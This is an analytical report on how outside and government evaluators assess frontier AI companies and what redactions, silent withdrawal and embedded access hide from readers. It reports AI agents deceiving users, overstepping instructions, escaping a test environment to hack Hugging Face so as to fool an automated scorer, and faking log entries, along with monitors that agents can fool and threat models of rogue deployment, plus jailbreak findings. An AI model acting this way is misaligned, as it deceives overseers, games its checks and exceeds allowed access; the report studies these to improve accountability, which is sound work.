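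Anthropic also published an internal review with the pilot, written by members of a team whose job is to challenge the company's safety arguments. These reviewers know Anthropic's systems far better than METR does, but Anthropic employs them. Bowman and colleagues report that both reviews endorsed the assessed level of risk and questioned some of the reasoning, and they agreed with most of the criticisms. The two endorsements are not fully independent, because METR read a draft of the internal review while working on its own review.

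According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the version of Anthropic's policy introduced in February 2026 requires outside review only if a model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic therefore decides for itself whether it has removed enough to need a reviewer. A report that omits important evidence but has no redactions, like the one on automated research, might never require outside review.

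In April, Anthropic gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's management and appoints some of its directors. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This partly addresses the problem of a company choosing its own reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has separate sections on redactions and on how Anthropic selects reviewers and gives them access. Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news, reported that the updated policy requires Anthropic to disclose any redactions in a public report and lets it divide an unredacted review among several reviewers. Dividing the review could bring in experts on each risk, but it might also mean that no single outsider sees the whole argument.

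The Trust did not request a review of the August report. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it should request one next time at the latest. The Next Web also wanted an external review, and pointed to an incident that Anthropic had redacted from the report. Claude, Anthropic's own model, had read the account of the incident and given a judgment on it. Readers have much less reason to rely on Claude's judgment than on METR's attestations, because Anthropic trained Claude and chose what to show it.

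## The Frontier Risk Report: four companies and the right to leave silently

OpenAI could block METR's reports on its models, and Anthropic could veto METR's 2026 reviews of its risk reports. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR could publish without any company's approval. But each company could remove or anonymise facts about itself, and could leave partway through without anyone outside the pilot learning that it had taken part.

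### How the pilot worked and what METR concluded

METR had announced the plan in a November 2025 progress report. METR would assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into public reports on the industry. The assessments would cover models that a company uses internally but has not released.

The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report, which appeared on May 19. The companies saw a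 draft a week earlier as a courtesy, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running if the company made a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months.

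The word "plausibly" is easy to leave out when summarizing the conclusion. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the findings, introduced the conclusion without it. This turned a judgment about what might have been possible into an unqualified statement about what AI models can do.

METR organised its evidence under the same three headings. The table draws on METR's progress report for March to June 2026, and the incident count comes from The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

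| Question | METR's finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | They could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, companies' accounts of how they used agents, and public information |
| Motive: would they try? | On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions. METR knew of no extreme attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. | 44 incidents, companies' own experiments, and the incentives that training created |
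| Opportunity: would safeguards stop them? | Monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied and an agent could fool or disable it. | Companies' accounts of their monitoring, experiments on models' reasoning, and a METR researcher's work inside Anthropic |

Readers can check some of this. Some of the incidents came from published system cards, and METR also tested public models. In one test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in four attempts. Anyone with the money could repeat that test. Outsiders can't repeat the tests of the internal models, and readers don't know exactly which models these were. 80,000 Hours noted that METR did not reveal whether Claude Mythos Preview was among them.

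METR still had to take the companies' word for part of the evidence. It thought that monitoring a model's reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. METR had relied on the same kind of assurance for GPT-5. It later wrote that its access had let it put a limit on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects", which seems too generous. The finding about long-term power also depends on how fully the companies reported their own incidents, because METR could not know about an attempt that a company had not disclosed.

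### The redaction summary statement

The report begins with a one-sentence "redaction summary statement". In it, METR asserts that, except where the report notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participating company. If METR had needed to warn readers about important redactions, it would have called the statement "qualified", the word financial auditors use for an opinion with reservations.

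A report can include an unqualified statement even if many details were redacted. METR explains in a footnote that it noted only redactions it considered "highly relevant" to its conclusions about risk, and that this was a subjective judgment. That is a higher bar than the word "important" in the statement suggests. The companies had a number of interesting details removed that supported METR's key claims, and METR neither qualified the statement nor marked where they had been, presumably because it thought it would have reached the same conclusions without them.

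Readers who see less of the support may still be right to be less confident than METR. Suppose METR starts 50% sure of a claim and sees five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. METR should then be 97% sure (odds of 32 to 1). Without any one of the five, it would be 94% sure, so no single piece is important to its conclusion. But a reader who also starts at 50% and sees only one piece should be 67% sure. Redactions that look harmless one at a time can therefore remove most of the visible case for a claim. An unqualified statement protects readers from this only if METR judged the redactions together.

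The public report may understate the evidence that agents are dangerous or the evidence that the safeguards work, depending on whether the missing details were further examples of agents deceiving their users or examples of monitors catching agents.

Like METR's attestations for Anthropic, the statement covers only redactions, so it can be true even if a company never gave METR a decisive fact.

When METR (2025) called the redactions in Anthropic's pilot sabotage report "justified on balance", it was judging whether Anthropic had good grounds for them. The 2026 statement is about whether the missing material matters to the conclusion. A redaction can meet one standard but not the other. For example, a description of an unpatched security hole might be both dangerous to publish and central to the argument.

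METR's unqualified statement in May is more credible because METR has since shown that it is willing to qualify such a statement. In November 2026, it published a review of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and warned that some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk were missing from the public version. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

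A report with no statement is harder to interpret. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published a summary of their tests of OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

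### What an absent company might have done

Each company in the pilot could leave for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could read METR's findings about its own systems and then withdraw. The public report names four participants, but readers can't tell whether others started and withdrew.

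Take a fifth company that the report does not mention. Suppose that 20% of companies have a serious problem with their internal AI agents and that half of all companies join the pilot, whether or not they have such a problem. Of those that join, 60% of the companies with a serious problem leave after reading their private report, as do 10% of the others, perhaps because the work takes up too much staff time. Counting those that never joined, 80% of companies with a problem will be absent from the public report, and 55% of those without one:

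P(problem | absent) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.55) = 0.16 / 0.60 ≈ 27%

If METR announced who had joined and who had left, a reader could do much better:

| What the reader knows about the fifth company | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|
| It never joined | 20% |
| It joined and then left | 60% |
| It is absent from the report | 27% |

In practice, readers can't calculate even the 27%, because it depends on what share of companies joined, which they don't know. The figure would be 21% if only one in ten had joined and 46% if nine in ten had. Because readers can't tell a company that withdrew from one that METR never invited, a company that left over a bad report benefits, while one that was never invited comes under some undeserved suspicion. This also weakens the pressure that sceptical readers can put on a silent company, which drives unraveling.

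Asking METR would not settle the matter. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff against confirming that they lack access to something, because this "reveals information by exclusion". If METR denied having worked with each company that had never joined, its refusal to comment on another company would reveal that the company had joined.

Silent exit also affects what readers can infer about the industry. In the example, companies with problems are more likely to leave, so a company that stays to the end has a 10% chance of a serious problem, compared with 20% at the start. The four companies in the report all agreed to remain in it. Even if METR's conclusion is right about all four, it may therefore be too favourable for companies missing from the report.

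### Missing names, criticisms and comparisons

A company could let METR publish a fact on condition that METR did not attribute it to that company. This makes it hard to tell how widespread a problem is. If a report describes three weaknesses in monitoring, each at an unnamed company, one company might have all three or three companies might have one each. The first case calls for urgent work at one company and the second for a change across the industry. A customer or regulator who needs to know about a particular company learns little in either case.

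Comparing companies by counting the findings that name them can mislead readers. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) picked out an OpenAI agent that ignored an instruction to use certain software and erased the evidence, and an Anthropic agent that cheated despite instructions not to. A company that publishes long system cards supplies more examples of this kind than one that publishes little. Anthropic had also let a METR researcher look for weaknesses in its monitoring, so readers know more about that system's flaws. 80,000 Hours cautioned against concluding that Anthropic was uniquely vulnerable, since it was only the first company to invite such a test.

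METR made "efforts not to invite salient comparisons" between companies on capabilities or safety. This was stricter than its usual rules, which allow staff to say that one company's model did better than another's on METR's tasks if public information supports the claim. Readers can't infer from the report which of the four companies is safest, or whether one is much closer than the others to the limits in METR's conclusion. This restraint is reasonable because a ranking based on such uneven evidence would probably put the company that had revealed the most at a disadvantage. But it also means that a company with better safeguards gets no public credit for them, so it has less reason to invest in them or to let METR publish the details.

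METR also left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. Taken literally, this means that a criticism that was well supported or directly relevant to the risk would have stayed in. Most careful writers would make the same choice about any single claim, but readers can't treat the absence of a criticism as a sign that METR looked and found nothing wrong. If METR had ten unrelated suspicions, each with a 30% chance of being right, it could reasonably leave out all of them, although three would be true on average. METR does not mention a similar rule for flattering claims. If weakly supported praise stayed in, the report would lean in the companies' favour.

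METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. For instance, it had a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. The Frontier Risk Report may therefore contain redactions that METR found unreasonable but didn't think were worth disputing.

Donors fund METR, and its *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR depends on the companies for access to unreleased models and internal records, which donors cannot provide. One reader commented below METR's online summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

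### Whether the access was worth the price

METR defends the pilot on the grounds that the companies gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier evaluations. It stands by its conclusions despite the limits it disclosed, and calls the pilot "an excellent step forward" towards a method that others could repeat. It also concedes that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

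This is a reasonable defence of the report as a source of information. Without the pilot, the public would have had only the four companies' separate accounts of their own internal agents, or no account at all. Most of the disclosed limits also do little to weaken METR's bounds on the risk. If METR saw the relevant evidence and judged it honestly, a missing name or an omitted comparison doesn't make the conclusion about all four companies wrong.

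Critics are more concerned about who sets the terms. In a response to the report, Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* objected that no federal framework requires companies to submit to independent assessment of these risks. The complaint intensified after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate on its premises. Their report opened with another unqualified redaction summary statement, which beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduced. But The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* pointed out that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to a single week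 of a two-month incident, and a redaction statement does not protect against such restrictions.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR. Thezvi took a middle position on the November review of Anthropic. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if there would otherwise have been no report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the company for the rest. METR has moved some way towards the critics. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth, with access to training data and the models involved.

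The reports since May suggest that giving evaluators deeper access does not necessarily leave readers better informed. Anthropic gave METR unusually detailed information, including figures on training, computing power and staff, and then heavily redacted the November review. When evaluators see more sensitive information, companies will want to keep more of it out of print. METR's conclusions may become more reliable while readers get less and less of the evidence they need to check them.

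METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public, but it doesn't commit to ending silent exit in its summary of the pilot. METR could address this by publishing a list of participating companies before the work begins. In the example of the fifth company, a reader could then tell a 20% risk from a 60% one. But a company worried about the findings might refuse to join, and METR could then neither write a private report nor warn the company about any problems.

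## Embedded assessments: reporting from inside a company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get nearly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually while working in the developer's offices. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one researcher spent three weeks there as part of the four-company pilot. That summer, METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI to find out why its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

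### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July for the three researchers from METR and Redwood, then invited them back twice in August to clear up questions and supply missing data. The visits totaled six days. The researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The assessors had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the last question, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement ruled out examining whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace the causes in training, and could take weeks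 or months. OpenAI set the period covered as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later.

On the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample can show how the attackers behaved, but not how many other agents had the same opportunity and didn't take it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used an unauthorised message board, whether or not they joined the attack. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined it. To check for gaps, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

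METR and Redwood could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, a research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. So they could read what the model had done, but could not test what it would have done if, for example, every task had been solvable.

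Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had AI agents read them and pick out passages for people to check. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents under investigation. Their analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and contained mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its account did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The researchers noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

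METR and Redwood had access to the raw test material, but for most of it they relied on a summary they could only partly check, much like readers of an evaluation report. They were less confident in their findings than they would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand, but they could not have finished in the time they had without AI agents.

### Two accounts of one incident

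METR and Redwood published a joint report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report. They did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking it was outside their scope. But both reports rely on OpenAI's records, and OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that METR and Redwood's work would inform its report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

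| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| What period does the report cover? | Early signs in May through to the response in July | June 26 to July 13, mostly from July 7 |
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to their test tasks | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it |
| Did they falsify records? | They tried, but no attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contained some faked entries, all small in scale |
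| How did the behaviour arise? | Training sometimes rewarded similar behaviour, which became more common | Outside the agreed scope |
| Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have helped? | Its review system would have flagged many of the actions | Outside the agreed scope, though its cyber filters would probably have blocked many of them |

Both accounts blame impossible tasks for much of the behaviour. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

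(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

METR and Redwood quote the test's creators, who estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. That is more than the 22% that no model has solved. Either the creators' estimate is too high, or models have sometimes got the right answer to an impossible task by cheating.

The disagreement about motive affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents wanted the answers, storing them more securely would remove the reason for the attack. But METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents could already generate the answers and spent nearly all their effort on convincing the scorer that they had earned them. Safer storage would not stop agents from trying to deceive whatever judges them. OpenAI also mentions attempts to trick its graders, but says the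 attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR and Redwood's explanation seems better supported, because they looked at the agents' stated reasons for joining the attack.

The two statements about falsified records could both be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use records other than the transcripts METR and Redwood received. The researchers found the faked entries easy to spot but could not rule out that some agents had successfully altered logs afterwards.

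OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of events. METR and Redwood could not assess this claim, one of OpenAI's most reassuring, because the agents' behaviour in other incidents was outside their scope. OpenAI's own report gives some reason for doubt. It describes agents leaving each other unauthorised messages during training in May. It also discloses that an alert on June 27 led staff to similar activity, and that the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

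Forlini pointed out that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents. METR and Redwood partly fill this gap by explaining that the instructions allowed only one method for each task and warned that any other would fail.

METR and Redwood describe the limits of their work in much more detail than OpenAI does. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. Their private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, whereas METR had left the tone of its GPT-5.6 Sol report unchanged. They knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and this influenced some of their drafting decisions.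 They stand by their conclusions, but readers should be more cautious about how serious the report makes each finding sound.

### Four ways to publish the findings

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to tell the public about an embedded assessment. In each case, the paper assumes that the developer receives the full findings.

| What the public gets | What a reader can infer | Cost to the developer |
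|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, because a company that had a review looks the same as one that didn't | Almost none |
| A statement with the company's name and the purpose and dates of the review | The company let outsiders in, but they may have found anything | Little, since the findings stay private |
| A summary of the scope, access, main findings, limits and recommendations | What the evaluators concluded and how far they could look, but not whether the evidence supports them | Some risk to its reputation, and time spent checking the text |
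| A detailed report that adds methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions | How well the evidence supports each conclusion | The most work, and the greatest risk of exposing secrets or weaknesses |

Charnock and colleagues warn that stating only that a review took place could create a false sense of security if readers mistake taking part for passing. They also consider an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings but not the statement. They object that adverse findings might then never reach the public.

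Readers could still learn a lot from the gap. Suppose again that 20% of models are dangerous, that an evaluator flags 90% of these and 10% of safe ones, and that the developer blocks every alarming report. When readers didn't know which half of all models the evaluator had tested, a missing report implied a 30% chance of danger. If they know that a review took place, the chance is much higher:

P(dangerous | review but no findings) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 69%

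Readers would have reached the same figure from an alarming report, so blocking one hides only the details. The inference is weaker if developers also block some good reports, perhaps to protect trade secrets. If they blocked one in five good reports, the chance of danger would be 45%. Either way, this kind of exit clause leaves readers much better informed than the silent exit in METR's four-company pilot.

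A summary can leave out most of what the evaluators found. One researcher each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from July 21 to August 11. Reuters reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report on the tests, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

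Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A fixed schedule makes a missing report easy to notice. They say each report should cover the scope, findings, evidence, limits and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The evaluator should have editorial control and tell readers whether any redactions matter to the conclusions. The developer should publish a response explaining which recommendations it will adopt and how, and why it rejects any important ones, then publish regular progress updates. The Belfer Center found that such public responses have been rare.

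Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers redact only information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. A company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. But "commercially sensitive" could cover much of the evidence about how a company trains and uses its models, so this limit works best if the evaluator can also tell readers when a redaction matters.

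### Labels for the depth of a check

Even a detailed report can leave readers unsure how much the evaluators verified and how much they took on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear:

| Level | What it tells a reader about the check | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditors relied heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mostly concern particular systems | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for advanced AI |
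| AAL-2 | They saw more non-public information, relied less on the company's word, and looked at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | They took still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They could rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The reader who was 90% confident in OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5 put the chance of danger at 4.4%. Two of those percentage points came from the possibility that an assurance was false. If the reader was worried about deliberate deception, an AAL-4 audit would remove most of those two points, though the company could still be honestly mistaken.

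A level describes how much certainty an audit provides, not what the auditors found. A company with serious problems could have an AAL-2 audit even if a safer company has only AAL-1. The label also doesn't show which risks the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects, but they accept that a single audit may focus on only some of these. An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, so they want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

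A single number also poorly describes an audit that is deep in some places and shallow in others, because it will overstate some parts or understate others. METR and Redwood had unusually deep access: they read the raw reasoning of more than a thousand OpenAI agents. But they relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that they had missed no critical steps between June 26 and July 6. They also did not examine the company's safeguards.

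### Objections to letting evaluators in

Companies worry that evaluators who work on site may overhear plans or see systems they didn't come to examine, and take that knowledge to a rival. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company can supervise evaluators, make them use its own laptops, screen what they take away, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. With strict enough terms, evaluators might be less of a risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival. These terms address leaks but don't settle what evaluators can publish. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

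A written record of a company's failings can also end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing one. The paper suggests that evaluators should warn the developer of any legal demand, where the law allows, and seek court protection for sensitive material. Beyond that, it argues that developers must largely accept the risk, because an assessment that could not uncover wrongdoing would give no assurance. That is a good reason to want assessments, but it gives a cautious company little reason to volunteer. A legal requirement for every developer would remove the disadvantage to those that agree to be assessed.

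Evaluators may also grow too close to the people they assess, or hope to work for the company later. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff, having colleagues outside the company review the findings, requiring evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and restricting later employment. US law already bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. Rotation is difficult because new evaluators have to learn the company's systems, and few people have the necessary skills.

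These measures protect the independence of individual evaluators better than that of their organisations. METR, for example, would still need access to unreleased models if it rotated its researchers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that METR had disclosed that it also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

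### The commitments and the terms so far

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams. According to Reuters, he said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

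The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluation organisations, endorsed the idea and set minimum conditions. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and receive payment that does not depend on the result.

Several organisations have also adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with a list of questions about an evaluation's conditions and conflicts of interest. The answers can help readers judge how thorough a test was. SecureBio used the standard to disclose that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but that it got only four. AEF-1 says that independent evaluators often need at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, so readers know that its report may omit dangers it had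 no time to look for.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, does not seem to meet the condition on commercial ties. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Accenture could therefore lose other income if its evaluators upset Anthropic, even if their fee doesn't depend on the findings.

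Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

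On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but considered them well short of Altman's promise. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the projects involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

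Apollo Research's publishing terms are the most fully described. Its team of six will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which would show readers that evidence is missing.

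That rule helps only if employees talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now tell evaluators less, and neither the evaluators nor their readers would know what they had missed.

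## Government evaluators: what they publish and what they withhold

Embedded evaluators have to agree with a company on what they can publish. Government evaluators often need a company's cooperation too, but they also answer to officials who can stop a report for reasons unrelated to the model, so their silence is harder to interpret than a developer's.

### Three successes in ten attempts

In November 2024, the US and UK institutes published a joint report on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The UK institute, AISI, has continued to publish results, and in 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts. Readers learn much more from that success rate than they would from a statement that the model "completed the test", which would also have been true.

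With both numbers, a reader can estimate the uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a standard formula that works reasonably well for small samples, and it reproduces the range of 74% to 89% that the AAIMES Network gives for 83 correct answers out of 100. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

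For 3 of 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once 44% of the time at the low end of that range and 99% of the time at the high end.

The count also separates cases that "completed the test" would lump together. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the model succeeds in 5% of attempts or in half of them, and knows that AISI made ten attempts:

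| What the report gives | Chance that the model succeeds half the time |
|---|---|
| "Completed the test" at least once | 71% |
| 1 of 10 attempts | 3% |
| 3 of 10 attempts | 92% |

Even the 71% is unreliable if the reader doesn't know the number of attempts. In 100 attempts, a model with a 5% success rate would almost certainly complete the test at least once, so the reader's estimate would still be 50% after reading the sentence.

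The interval covers only chance variation across ten attempts at the same simulated network, so it reveals little about how the model would do on another. The count also doesn't show how far the seven failed attempts got, but published logs would.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released less detail about its tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators posed as ordinary users in spring 2026 and tried to plan an attack. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests or took other protective steps, but the investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours.

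The 12-hour limit gives readers an idea of the effort involved, but not a success rate. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing platforms. GAO didn't name individual platforms in its detailed findings, and it withheld the prompts and methods that got past the safeguards.

GAO concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable. But the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience, so a viable plan doesn't show how much the AI contributed. OpenAI asked where the details had come from, and GAO pointed to further information in its methodology.

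### A finished study and a halt to publication

NIST completed a study of AI vulnerabilities in 2024 and had still not published it when WIRED reported on it the following year. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises WIRED's account. About 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to break several AI systems. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company, and representatives of the companies whose systems were being tested attended.

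The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama, for example, would share information about joining terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The researchers also found that some risk categories in NIST's own guidance were too vague to be useful.

Several people familiar with the study told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. One participant suspected political opposition to work on diversity, and another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent department, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment, so these differing explanations rest on unnamed sources.

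If the results were withheld for political reasons, their absence is not evidence that the systems did unusually badly. The leaked total is also hard to interpret, because the press account doesn't give the number of attempts or break the 139 methods down by system. One product might account for most of them. Until the leak, readers had no reason to suspect that a result was missing.

In June 2026, US administration officials told CAISI, NIST's testing unit, to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the order to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing and to share its findings inside the government. It had expanded its pre-release work the month before,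 when Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Both CAISI evaluations he cited were of DeepSeek models. A reader of only those two reports would learn about weaknesses in Chinese models but not whether American models had similar ones.

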